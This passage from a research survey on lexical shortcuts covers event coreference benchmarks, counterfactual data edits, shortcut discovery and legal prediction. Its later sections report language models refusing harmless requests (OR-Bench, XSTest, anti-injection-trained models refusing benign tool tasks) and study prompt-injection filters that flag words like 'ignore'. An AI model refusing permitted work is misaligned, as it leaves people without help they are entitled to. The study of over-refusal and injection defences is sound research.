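Ding and colleagues tried such edits on two reports from ECB+ about AMD's takeover of SeaMicro. One says that AMD will "pay" $334 million, and the other says that it "shelled out" that sum. Held and colleagues' system gave the pair a score of 0.17. When Ding and colleagues changed "pay" to "shelled out", the score rose to 0.99, even though the edited sentence read "AMD will shelled out". Ding and colleagues' own system, trained on edited texts, gave 0.99 both times. Its score fell almost to zero when they replaced AMD with Intel in one report, or SeaMicro with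 Cisco. There are no scores for Held and colleagues' system on these name edits, as with the swap tests by Yao and colleagues.

In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Artzi and colleagues (2020) proposed adding such edits to standard test sets. A contrast set is a test example together with slightly edited versions of it, most of which change the right answer. People who know the dataset write the edits by hand, so the texts are more natural than those in template-based tests like HANS. Across ten datasets, models scored lower on the contrast sets than on the original tests, by up to 25 points. A stricter measure is the share of sets in which a model gets every example right. In the table above, trigger matching is right on two of the four pairs and participant matching on three, but neither gets the whole set right.

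### ECB+ with metaphorical triggers

In *Generating Harder Cross-document Event Coreference Resolution Datasets using Metaphoric Paraphrasing*, Ahmed, Wang and colleagues (2024) created ECB+META by editing the triggers throughout ECB+'s development and test sets. GPT-4 suggested five metaphors for each trigger and used the one that fitted best. One version replaces triggers with single words, such as "slaying" for "killing", and the other with phrases, such as "snuffing out the flame of life of".

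The rewriting makes simple trigger matching much less useful. When Zhukova and colleagues ran their same-lemma rule on both collections, its score for events fell from 61.1 on ECB+ to 28.3 on the version with phrases. Averaging the component scores they list gives 54.5 and 29.9 instead, which is still a large drop. For people, places and other entities, the score barely changed, from 59.8 to 59.5, so the rewriting seems to have changed little of their wording.

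Ahmed and colleagues tested several systems on both versions. Each system first filters the pairs, either with the lemma-based filter from 2023 or, as Held and colleagues do, by finding each mention's nearest neighbours in a trained vector space. Then either GPT-4, answering yes or no, or a scorer trained on ordinary ECB+ classifies the remaining pairs.

| System (CoNLL F1) | ECB+ | Single-word metaphors | Phrase metaphors |
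|---|---|---|---|
| Lemma filter alone | 74.1 | 49.8 | 54.0 |
| Lemma filter and trained scorer | 78.1 | 60.9 | 50.6 |
| Nearest neighbours and trained scorer | 78.0 | 71.4 | 54.8 |
| Lemma filter and GPT-4 | 78.2 | 62.5 | 55.6 |
| Nearest neighbours and GPT-4 | 67.7 | 60.2 | 55.5 |

Part of the drop comes from the filters, which can discard a coreferent pair before it reaches the scorer. Even with a perfect scorer, B-cubed recall after the lemma filter would fall from 81.5% on ECB+ to 51.3% with phrases. After the nearest-neighbour filter, it would fall only from 94.9% to 85.6%, so the nearest-neighbour system is the better test of the trained scorer. That system lost about 7 points with single words and 23 with phrases.

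Metaphors made little difference to a human annotator, who gave the same coreference verdict about 98% of the time on a small sample. In one of the few mistakes, the annotator took two reports about Indian naval ships and pirates to describe the same event. One said the navy had caught pirates "in the law's net", meaning an arrest, and the other said a ship "throws a net over" pirate vessels, meaning an interception.

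The 23-point drop may overstate how much the scorer relies on matching words. A scorer that compared the meanings of triggers could also fail on "snuffing out the flame of life of" if its training data contained only plainly worded news. Single words like "slaying" are closer to ordinary synonyms, and the drop was much smaller with them.

Ahmed and colleagues also compared the nearest-neighbour system's decisions on 142 pairs that appeared in all three versions. The coreferent pairs it linked correctly in all three had matching triggers each time. When it missed a link it had found in ECB+, the rewriting had made the triggers different. Making the triggers different also removed some of its false links. Unfamiliar language could also remove both correct and false links by lowering every score, but that would not explain why the surviving links had matching triggers.

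Later systems have used the same test. In *Employing Discourse Coherence Enhancement to Improve Cross-Document Event and Entity Coreference Resolution*, Chen, Li and Zhu (2025) choose two sentences from related articles and insert them between the two event mentions, so that the scorer receives one connected text. They report better results than several earlier systems on ECB+, ECB+META and a Wikipedia dataset. The extra sentences could supply event arguments missing from the original sentences.

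### Using a language model to write training pairs

Ding and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to edit training pairs so that the label changed. For a coreferent pair, it does the following:

1. It lists five expressions similar to the first mention's trigger.
2. It uses each one in a sentence about a different event, with new participants, times and places but a similar structure.
3. The new sentence replaces the original one, the surrounding sentences stay as they were, and the pair's label becomes "different events".

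In one original pair, both reports say that the actress Esther Williams had died in her sleep aged 91. In the edited version, the first report contains the sentence "The renowned musician Prince departed from this world in his studio in Minneapolis", but the sentences around it are still about Williams.

Turning a non-coreferent pair into a coreferent one takes more rewriting, because all the details have to agree. GPT-3.5 rewrites the second text, describing the same event with a different trigger and paraphrasing the surrounding sentences, and this new version replaces the first text. For example, a report that a Microsoft update will "protect" customers is paired with one saying that Microsoft has "secured" them.

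Ding and colleagues added two edited pairs for each of the 14,300 original pairs. The share of coreferent pairs with similar triggers fell from 70% to 20%, which made different triggers a weaker sign of different events. But the method rarely creates pairs like Denmark and Spain, where the triggers match but the events differ, because GPT-3.5 changes the trigger in both kinds of edit. A trigger match therefore remains good evidence of coreference in the enlarged training set. The new non-coreferent pairs can still teach the scorer to compare arguments, since they have triggers with similar meanings but different participants.

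The table gives CoNLL F1 for Held and colleagues' system as published, as reproduced by Ding and colleagues, and when trained with the edited pairs.

| Training and test data | Published | Reproduced | With edited pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECB+ | 85.7 | 84.2 | 86.0 |
| FCC | 64.4 | 67.7 | 70.3 |
| GVC | 83.7 | 82.1 | 84.4 |
| Trained on ECB+, tested on FCC | Not reported | 42.5 | 49.9 |
| Trained on FCC, tested on ECB+ | Not reported | 40.3 | 45.4 |

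On ECB+, the edited pairs raised the score by 1.8 points over the reproduced system but by only 0.3 over the published one. The reproduced system is the fairer baseline because the researchers trained it themselves under the same conditions. However, if their run fell short of the published score for some avoidable reason, the gain over a better run might be smaller.

The results on unfamiliar data are more convincing. On FCC, the reproduced system scored 42.5, about the same as Bugert and colleagues' same-lemma rule (42.9), and the edited pairs added more than seven points. In the other direction, on ECB+, even the improved system scored 45.4, far below the 61.9 of their simplest same-lemma rule.

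For individual pairs, the gain on FCC after training on ECB+ came from finding more links, with recall rising from 36% to 55% while precision fell from 77% to 72%. We would expect this if the edits mainly trained the scorer to accept different triggers. When Ding and colleagues also trained on FCC, B-cubed precision rose from 61.6% to 74.7% and recall rose slightly, so in that case the system became better at separating similar events.

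They also examined 100 of the baseline's errors on FCC that the new system had corrected, half of them false links and half missed links. In 25 of the 50 false links, the baseline had linked events whose arguments clearly differed, such as Denmark and Spain. In 24 of the 100 cases, the annotation was wrong. Two mentions of England's upcoming World Cup semi-final, for example, were labeled as different events. The new system's matches with these wrong labels were counted as corrections. The sample also excludes any new errors that the edited pairs introduced.

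### What the edits have to change

In another experiment on ECB+, Ding and colleagues varied what they added to the 14,300 original pairs. Every enlarged training set had 42,800 pairs.

| Added pairs | Coreferent pairs with similar triggers | CoNLL F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 83.2 |
| Edits that keep the original trigger | 91% | 82.9 |
| Edits with new triggers and looser changes to the context | 20% | 84.0 |
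| Edits from the full method | 20% | 85.0 |
| Invented sentences about what happened before and after | 20% | 81.5 |
| Pairs with arguments or triggers blanked out | Not reported | 81.1 |

Edits that kept the original trigger strengthened the link between matching triggers and coreference, and the score fell by 0.3. That drop could easily be chance, but tripling the training data clearly didn't help by itself. Varying the triggers wasn't enough either. Adding invented background sentences, an idea from earlier work with a specially designed scorer, lowered the score even though the triggers varied just as much.

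Blanking words out did worst because it often produced wrong labels. The method replaced an argument or trigger in one of two coreferent mentions with an unknown-word token and relabelled the pair as "different events". But two reports can describe the same purchase of SeaMicro even if only one names the buyer. Training on such pairs teaches a scorer to reject correct links.

### Why edited data can fail to help

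Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2020) made this approach popular with *Learning the Difference That Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*. Crowd workers made minimal edits to film reviews to reverse the sentiment, and to NLI examples to change the label. Classifiers trained only on the originals did poorly on the revised texts, and vice versa. Classifiers trained on both did well on both and were less sensitive to incidental details such as a film's genre. A word that appears in both versions of a text can't predict the label across that pair when the labels are opposite.

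Better results on revised texts may not carry over to other data. Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) compared augmented and ordinary NLI training sets of similar size in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*. The augmented data gave no better generalisation, and models trained on it were sometimes less robust on challenge sets. A fair comparison requires equal numbers of examples, because annotators could write new examples in the time they spend revising existing ones.

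Joshi and He (2022) offer two explanations in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*. One is that editing some useful features can keep a model from learning others that the editors left unchanged. Suppose that in the invented set of 1,000 pairs, the dates match in 180 of the 200 coreferent pairs and in 160 of the other 800, giving an odds ratio of 36. Someone then copies each coreferent pair, changes one team's name, and labels the copy "different events". The copies keep their original dates, so dates now match in 340 of 1,000 non-coreferent pairs, and the odds ratio falls to about 17. Dates are as informative about real events as before, but a scorer trained on these data may rely on them less.

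Their other explanation is that editing can strengthen an existing shortcut. If annotators usually create a contradiction by adding "not", the revised data will link negation to contradiction even more closely than the originals did.

Ding and colleagues partly avoid the problem with dates because their prompt asks GPT-3.5 to change the participants, times and places together. However, the resulting edits aren't very small, and they can leave new giveaways. For example, a sentence about Prince is out of place in the middle of an article about Esther Williams, whereas a newly written coreferent sentence fits the text around it. A scorer could learn to reject any passage with a sentence that doesn't belong. That cue wouldn't help on real articles, so it can't explain the higher test scores, but it might make the edits less effective.

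Their results also allow a rough version of Huang and colleagues' comparison. The reproduced system scored 84.2 on ECB+ when trained on about 40,000 original pairs, and 85.0 when trained on a mixture of 42,800 original and edited pairs. The edited pairs seem to help somewhat more than extra original ones, although some training settings differed. Adding more edited pairs did not bring further gains. On FCC, one edited pair per original raised B-cubed F1 from 59.6 to 64.4, but five raised it only to 62.8.

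### Finding a shortcut and checking it with edits

People can only edit out a shortcut that they have thought of. *UNMASK*, from August 2026, automates the search and then checks by editing whether a particular classifier uses what it finds. For NLI, it works as follows:

1. **Proposing patterns.** GPT-4o reads batches of examples without labels and suggests surface patterns. It writes each one as a line of code that is true or false for any example, such as whether the premise and hypothesis share more than two words.
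2. **Counting.** The method measures how strongly each pattern is associated with each label, correcting for the number of tests, and repeats the test on held-out examples. From 5,000 MNLI examples, GPT-4o proposed 625 patterns. Removing duplicates and faulty code left 172, and the ten best went forward.
3. **Editing.** GPT-4o rewrites examples to remove a pattern without changing the right label. The code checks that the pattern has gone, and another language model, Qwen3-32B, labels the new text without seeing the intended answer. If a check fails, GPT-4o tries again.
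4. **Measuring.** The classifier counts as using a pattern if removing it lowers the probability of the associated label by more than three percentage points on average, and the drop is statistically significant.

By this test, BERT used nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa used six. The table shows five of the ten. The changes appear to be BERT's, averaged over three training runs.

| Pattern | Associated label | Odds ratio | Change after removal (points) | Classed as used by |
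|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | Entailment | 3.5 | −15.0 | Both |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as the premise | Neutral | 3.3 | −11.1 | Both |
| Negation in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.9 | −7.9 | Both |
| "There", "is", "are" or "was" in the premise, "no" or "none" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 5.4 | −6.8 | BERT only |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in the premise, "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.0 | −7.4 | Neither |

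The last pattern has the highest odds ratio of the ten, but neither model has been shown to use it. *UNMASK* presents this result as proof that a strong association in the data does not guarantee that a model will use it. That may be true in general, but this result is weak evidence for it. The change of 7.4 points is larger than for some patterns that BERT was judged to use, and with only 27 distinct examples, the test would detect an effect of that size about a third of the time.

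A reviewer checked 100 accepted edits from two tasks and found that 94 had kept the right label and 98 had removed the pattern. In one example, the hypothesis said that neither Hindu nor Buddhist temples in Nepal may take the pagoda form "because no one knows this construction style". GPT-4o changed this to say that they "cannot" take that form because the style "is unknown". The code counted the negation as removed because "cannot" was not on its list of negative words. The same edit removed three other patterns, so each pattern's measured effect may include the effects of others. *UNMASK* describes its figures as upper limits on what each pattern contributes.

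### Why no sentiment word counted as a shortcut

The method gave a very different result for sentiment. It found ten predictive patterns in each of two collections of film reviews, such as the presence of "superb" or "stupid", with an average odds ratio of about five. It had enough examples to test 13 of the 20 patterns and classed none of those as used by BERT. Removing them changed the predicted probability by less than one point on average.

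*UNMASK* suggests in one place that the model has learned to ignore these words, but the test can't show that. The edit has to preserve the review's sentiment, so a review that loses "superb" must use other words to express approval. A model that relied heavily on sentiment words could use those instead. When the researchers erased the information about these patterns from BERT's internal vectors, its accuracy on one collection fell from 92% to 72%, so it evidently depended on that information. The edits show only that it did not depend on one particular word. That is reassuring in a sentiment classifier, and we would want the same from a coreference scorer when "defeated" becomes "beat".

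### Training with the discovered patterns

The same code can sort training examples into groups by label and by whether a pattern is present. Methods such as last-layer retraining can then use these groups without hand labelling. The table shows accuracy on HANS for NLI and worst-group accuracy on CivilComments for some of the methods that *UNMASK* tested.

| Method | HANS, BERT | HANS, RoBERTa | CivilComments, BERT | CivilComments, RoBERTa |
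|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 52.4 | 74.5 | 59.0 | 55.7 |
| Product of experts | 63.8 | 78.0 | 66.0 | 64.9 |
| Product of experts with group weights | 65.0 | 78.6 | 64.7 | 61.8 |
| Retraining the whole model on balanced groups | 56.8 | 76.7 | 67.0 | 71.8 |
| Last-layer retraining | No gain | No gain | 71.8 | 72.1 |

Of these four methods, product of experts with group weights did best on HANS but worst on CivilComments, where last-layer retraining did best. On MNLI, last-layer retraining lowered BERT's worst-group accuracy from 62% to 38%. The proposed explanation is that a new final layer can't correct the NLI patterns because they are spread over three labels and involve comparing two sentences. In CivilComments, the shortcut is mostly that mentions of religion, race or sexuality predict the label "toxic". If the network already separates toxic comments well, changing the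 final weights may be enough.

BERT's gain of 12.6 points on HANS looks large partly because ordinary BERT scored nine or ten points lower here than in earlier studies. Its final score of 65% is slightly below what those studies achieved with the product of experts. The CivilComments result is more impressive. Kirichenko and colleagues had reached 70.1% with groups based on hand-labelled identities, and the automatically found groups did at least as well. Six of the ten patterns contained identity terms, although GPT-4o had not seen any identity labels.

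The editing step's contribution to this is harder to judge. Leaving out the one CivilComments pattern that failed a stricter editing test raised BERT's score from 70.7% to 71.8%, well within the variation between training runs. The search for patterns seems to matter more. With last-layer retraining, groups based on the ten words with the highest PMI gave 64.8%, compared with 71.8% for the discovered patterns. With the product of experts, however, the PMI words did better, at 69.3% against 66.0%. In that case, the classifier trained with the discovered patterns wrongly flagged fewer harmless comments that mention an identity, but it missed more toxic comments.

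A smaller response to edits also does not guarantee a better classifier. Last-layer retraining reduced the average effect of removing the NLI patterns by 62%, compared with 52% for the product of experts, but only the product of experts improved accuracy on HANS. A model can respond less to a cue because it has learned something better or because its predictions have become less accurate in general. Reports of edit tests therefore need to include ordinary accuracy.

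### Patterns in preference data

*UNMASK* also applies the search and the counts to RewardBench2, a benchmark for reward models. A reward model scores a language model's answers, and developers use those scores to train the language model. Each example in the benchmark has a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected one.

In the part that tests whether answers stay on topic, answers over 300 words were more likely to be rejected (odds ratio 6.4). In the mathematics part, answers containing the phrase "let me help you solve this step by step" were more likely to be preferred (odds ratio 22.7). In the safety part, refusing a request for personal information was a near-perfect predictor of the preferred answer (odds ratio 161).

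These are only counts, because the researchers did not test a reward model. Some of the patterns are probably legitimate evidence too. Refusing to give out personal information is often the right response, so a reward model that favours such refusals may be correct, while one that favours any answer with an apology is not. Adding "sorry" to an answer that still reveals the information could distinguish these two models.

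None of the 95 candidate patterns was significant in the part that tests whether answers follow precise instructions. That part may have no surface cues, or it may have cues that a line of code can't express. *UNMASK* can't detect shortcuts based on topic, style or meaning unless they affect something countable, such as particular words, length or formatting.

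## Shortcuts in applied classifiers and large language models

Much of the evidence on lexical shortcuts comes from small models trained on research benchmarks. Tests have found similar errors in large language models and in classifiers built to forecast court decisions or screen messages to chatbots. The training data can contain similar cues too, as *UNMASK* found in preference data for reward models.

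### Predicting the outcome of employment claims

In legal judgment prediction, a model forecasts how a court will decide a case. The forecast is most useful before the hearing, but researchers can rarely get documents from that stage. They usually train models on published judgments, which judges write once they know the outcome, so a phrase like "claimant failed to" can reveal the result.

*Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction* (Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues, 2026) examined this problem using 33,158 claims decided by the UK Employment Tribunal, which hears disputes between workers and employers. A classifier had to predict whether each claim ended in a win, a loss or some other outcome, such as a deferred decision, from a few words describing the claim, such as "discrimination due to age", and a short summary of the facts. Language models had extracted both texts from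 the judgment. The instructions for the summaries were meant to keep the outcome out, but traces of it remained.

Two specialists in employment law read the inputs for the 1,128 test claims, and at least one of them marked 289 (26%) as revealing the outcome. All but one of the standard classifiers scored substantially higher on these leaky claims than on the clean ones. The exception, which did about equally well on both, counts single words and so cannot detect a phrase such as "was unfairly dismissed". If the leaky claims were simply easier, this classifier should have done better on them too.

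To find the phrases responsible, Watson and colleagues took the 5,000 most frequent three-word sequences and asked DeepSeek, a large language model, whether each could reveal the outcome. DeepSeek had no access to the outcomes or the classifier's weights. It flagged 200 sequences, and the researchers tested a classifier with and without those sequences.

| Three-word sequences available to the classifier | Macro-F1 |
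|---|---|
| All, in training and testing | 62.3 |
| All in training, flagged ones removed from the test | 60.9 |
| Flagged ones removed before training | 61.6 |
| Only the flagged ones | 56.1 |

The flagged phrases alone were enough to predict outcomes better than the legal specialists, who scored about 51 on the same inputs. Yet removing the phrases lowered the score by only 1.4 points, or 0.7 after retraining, and differences this small could partly be chance. In Verma's fake-news corpus, too, a strong cue was easy to replace because many others were available.

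Watson and colleagues conclude that the classifier can still learn something useful once the giveaways are removed, but this depends on how well DeepSeek identified them. When a law professor and a PhD candidate checked 30 of the sequences, DeepSeek's labels matched the professor's on 53% and the candidate's on 67%. DeepSeek had flagged 20 of the 30, so a reviewer who called every sequence a giveaway would also have matched it on 67%. One of the flagged phrases with a heavy weight, "unauthorised deduction from", is part of the usual name for a claim about unpaid wages, which a worker would know before the hearing. Other giveaways probably remain in the text, so 61.6 may still be too high for a real forecast. Watson and colleagues cite an earlier study of the European Court of Human Rights in which scores fell when the models used documents from before the judgment, though those documents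 may also have lacked relevant facts.

### Prompt-injection filters and alarming words

A prompt injection is text that tries to make a language model disregard its instructions. Some developers place a filter in front of the model, often a small classifier that labels each input as an attack or harmless. Words like "ignore" are common in attacks, but they also appear in harmless inputs, such as when someone asks whether they can ignore a warning in their code.

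Li and Liu (2024), in *InjecGuard*, built a test set called NotInject to measure false alarms on such inputs. They compared word frequencies in attacks and ordinary requests, then had GPT-4o-mini and three people with security expertise remove irrelevant words from the resulting list. GPT-4o-mini used the remaining 113 words to write 339 texts, and people checked that all of them were harmless. A third of the texts contain one trigger word (a word that sets off the filter, not the trigger of an event), a third contain two and a third contain three.

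The table gives the percentage of harmless texts that each system flagged, in NotInject and in two general collections.

| System | NotInject | Other harmless texts |
|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard | 99.1 | 73.2 |
| Deepset | 94.7 | 65.9 |
| Fmops | 94.4 | 65.4 |
| ProtectAIv2 | 43.4 | 13.8 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 13.3 | 9.2 |
| InjecGuard (Li and Liu's filter) | 12.7 | 14.3 |
| LakeraGuard | 12.4 | 9.1 |

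The second column matters because a filter can raise false alarms for reasons unrelated to trigger words. PromptGuard flagged nearly every NotInject text, but it flagged almost three quarters of the other harmless texts too. ProtectAIv2 is a clearer case of relying on trigger words, since its false-alarm rate on NotInject was three times its rate on the other harmless texts. But the collections also differ in topic and style, so the NotInject sentences with their trigger words removed would have made a better comparison.

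To reduce bias in their trained filter, Li and Liu first gave it each token in its vocabulary separately, much as Gardner and colleagues gave single-word inputs to NLI models. No single token is an attack, so any token the filter flagged was a sign of bias. They then had GPT-4o-mini write 1,000 harmless texts containing the flagged tokens, and retrained the filter from scratch with these texts added to the training data. This cut false alarms on NotInject from 35.7% to 12.7%. Continuing to train the existing filter on the new texts lowered the rate only to 31.9%.

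Earlier, adding 435 generated examples intended to cover attacks in formats such as emails and tables had raised the false alarm rate from 24.8% to 35.7%. The improvement from retraining may be smaller in use than in testing, because GPT-4o-mini wrote both the new training texts and the test texts from similar instructions.

In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) tested newer safety classifiers, which look for harmful content in general, on NotInject. One of them, Granite Guardian, falsely flagged 1.8% of texts with one trigger word (2 of 113) and 10.6% of texts with three (12 of 113). This is reasonable evidence that the trigger words matter, although the counts are small.

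The same researchers also used PHTest, a set of automatically generated harmless prompts that look unsafe, such as "how to kill a mosquito". The smallest Granite Guardian model flagged 72% of them, WildGuard 23% and Llama Guard 3 5%. Lek and colleagues attribute these false alarms to the usual practice of training classifiers to predict a single verdict of "safe" or "unsafe". Their own classifier, which instead compares how well each verdict explains the words of the text, flagged 12%. But Llama Guard 3 also predicts a single verdict and had fewer false alarms, so the training method can't be the only cause. A low false-alarm rate doesn't by itself show that a classifier is good, since one that never flags anything has no false alarms.

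### Refusals of harmless requests

Chatbots can make the same mistake without a separate filter, by refusing a harmless request. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Hasan and Biswas, 2026) tested 21 language models with publicly available weights. On OR-Bench's harmless prompts, which resemble unsafe ones, refusal rates ranged from 0.26% for a small DeepSeek model to 40.7% for Airavata, an Indian model. On XSTest, which pairs safe prompts with unsafe ones of similar structure, Llama-3-8B refused 4.2% of the safe prompts and Qwen-2.5-7B refused 0.4%.

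Refusal rates like these can reflect a prompt's topic as well as its words. One refused prompt, which asked for help with a website for debatable content and free speech, contains no obviously alarming word. Identity words may provide stronger evidence that words themselves cause refusals. In another benchmark, Llama-3.1-8B refused 16% of the harmless prompts about Jewish people, compared with 9% of all harmless prompts. Llama-3-8B refused to respond to a message from someone who was proud to be Jewish. Hasan and Biswas conclude that identity words alone can cause refusals, but they did not test the same prompts with those words changed.

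In *Which Words a Model Fears*, Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) took harmless OR-Bench prompts that a model tended to refuse and replaced one word in each with a synonym that had no association with harm. This lowered the refusal rate by 3 to 28 percentage points across eight models. Replacing a word that had little influence changed the rate by at most 2 points, so rewording alone was not enough to lower it much. The right response is the same before and after the edit, as it is when "beat" replaces "defeated" in a match report. The researchers chose influential words, so an average word would have less effect.

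They also added a single alarming word to the end of 20 harmless prompts that one model, Qwen3.5-4B, almost never refused. The refusal rate was 37 points higher than when they added a neutral word. This result is harder to interpret because the model treated the extra word as part of the request in nearly all the refusals, and a person might also wonder what the user was now asking for.

Some developers fine-tune a language model to resist prompt injection instead of adding a filter. In *The Autonomy Tax*, Li and Zhao (2026) tested two such methods, StruQ and SecAlign, on 61 harmless technical texts containing phrases like "override timeout settings". The table shows the percentage of these texts that were refused.

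| Model | Before this training | After StruQ | After SecAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0 | 70.5 | 24.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 0 | 54.5 | 36.1 |

Li and Zhao attribute the refusals to keyword matching, but another of their results suggests a broader cause. They gave the models 97 harmless tasks that required tools, in areas such as banking and travel. Llama-3-8B with SecAlign refused to act on 47% of them at the first step, before it had read any outside text. That is nearly twice its refusal rate on the texts with security phrases, so the training seems to have made the model refuse more in general. Meta's version of SecAlign, built on a newer Llama model, refused only 0.2% of the time on harmless text. That figure can't come from the same 61 texts, since a single refusal would be 1.6%, but it suggests that training against prompt injection doesn't have to cause this problem.

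### Large language models on event coreference

Researchers can prompt an existing language model to decide whether two mentions refer to the same event, or they can fine-tune a model on labelled pairs. Early results from prompting were poor. Claude 2 scored 56.9 CoNLL F1 on ECB+ in 2024, and GPT-4 scored 70.0, both below the lemma rule.

Ding and colleagues also prompted models with one pair at a time. GPT-4 judged 74.0% of the pairs correctly, GPT-3.5 68.4% and a small Llama 2 model 36.8%. Their figures imply that only about a third of the pairs were coreferent, so always answering "different events" would have scored about 66%. GPT-4 answered "same event" for 56% of the pairs, and Llama 2 for 93%. Trigger matching could produce these extra false links, but so could a general tendency to answer "same event". Adding four worked examples to the prompt lowered GPT-4's accuracy.

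Results from prompting also depend on the rest of the system. *Okay, Let's Do This!* (2024) reports scores of 79.2 on ECB+ and 55.8 on GVC for GPT-3.5, and 76.6 and 60.0 for the small Llama 2 model. Both ECB+ scores are higher than GPT-4's 70.0, although GPT-4 was the stronger model. Llama 2's ECB+ score is close to the 76.4 that Ahmed and colleagues' lemma-based filter gets without any model. If Llama 2 judged only pairs that had passed such a filter, it could have reached that score by accepting nearly all of them.

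Min, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Synergetic Event Understanding*, suggest that prompted models did worse than much smaller fine-tuned ones because a few examples in a prompt can't convey all of the annotators' detailed rules, and because a collection with hundreds of articles was too long for the models to process at once. They combined the two approaches by having GPT-4 explain each mention using the rest of its article, then add details about the people and places involved and any dates it could infer. A fine-tuned RoBERTa model took this explanation and the article as input. The combined system beat the previous best scores by 1 point on ECB+, 2.7 on GVC and 7 on FCC. The large gain on FCC's football reports makes sense, because the explanations can supply the opponents and dates that distinguish one defeat from another.

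Fine-tuned systems, such as the one from Yao and colleagues, still have the higher scores on ECB+ among those described here.

Newer models do very well on a simpler version of the task. In *From Single- to Cross-Document*, Wen, Han and colleagues (2026) prompted language models to say whether two events from Chinese news were the same. Guessing would score about 50%.

| Model, prompted (accuracy in per cent) | Same article | Different articles |
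|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Pro | 97.4 | 96.4 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 97.0 | 93.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 95.0 | 91.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 96.3 | 85.7 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 93.0 | 74.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 86.8 | 73.3 |

These percentages are for single pairs, so they are not comparable with CoNLL F1. Language models, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and Claude 4.5 Opus from the table, also proposed the answers, although people reviewed every question. To discourage surface matching, Wen and colleagues removed pairs linked by words such as "afterward" and "because", which indicate the order or cause of events but little about coreference. There is no score for a rule that answers "same event" whenever the triggers match, so it is unclear how much of the 96% requires comparing participants and dates.

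The metaphors in ECB+META test word matching more directly. When metaphorical phrases replaced the triggers, prompted GPT-4 lost about half as many points as the fine-tuned scorer with the same filter, though it started ten points lower. GPT-4 therefore seems to have depended less on the original wording, but it also wrote the metaphors, which may have made them easier for it to interpret.

### Closed models and memorised tests

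Outside researchers usually see only a commercial model's answers. If a chatbot refuses a question about killing mosquitoes, the cause might be the word "kill", a separate filter, hidden instructions from the developer or a general tendency to refuse. Zhang and colleagues had the weights of their eight models, so they could also measure how an alarming word changed a model's internal vectors just before it began to answer. Li and Liu point out, however, that the developers of several filters released the weights but not the training data, so outsiders cannot count how often "ignore" appeared in attacks and in harmless text.

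Good results can also mislead if a model was trained on the test data. ECB+ dates from 2014 and NotInject from 2024, so either could be in a newer model's training data. That data may also include other coverage of an event. A language model that has learned that AMD bought SeaMicro can link two reports of the takeover without comparing their details. Watson and colleagues give a similar warning about tribunal cases. The judgments are public, so a language model asked to predict an outcome may have been trained on the judgment itself.
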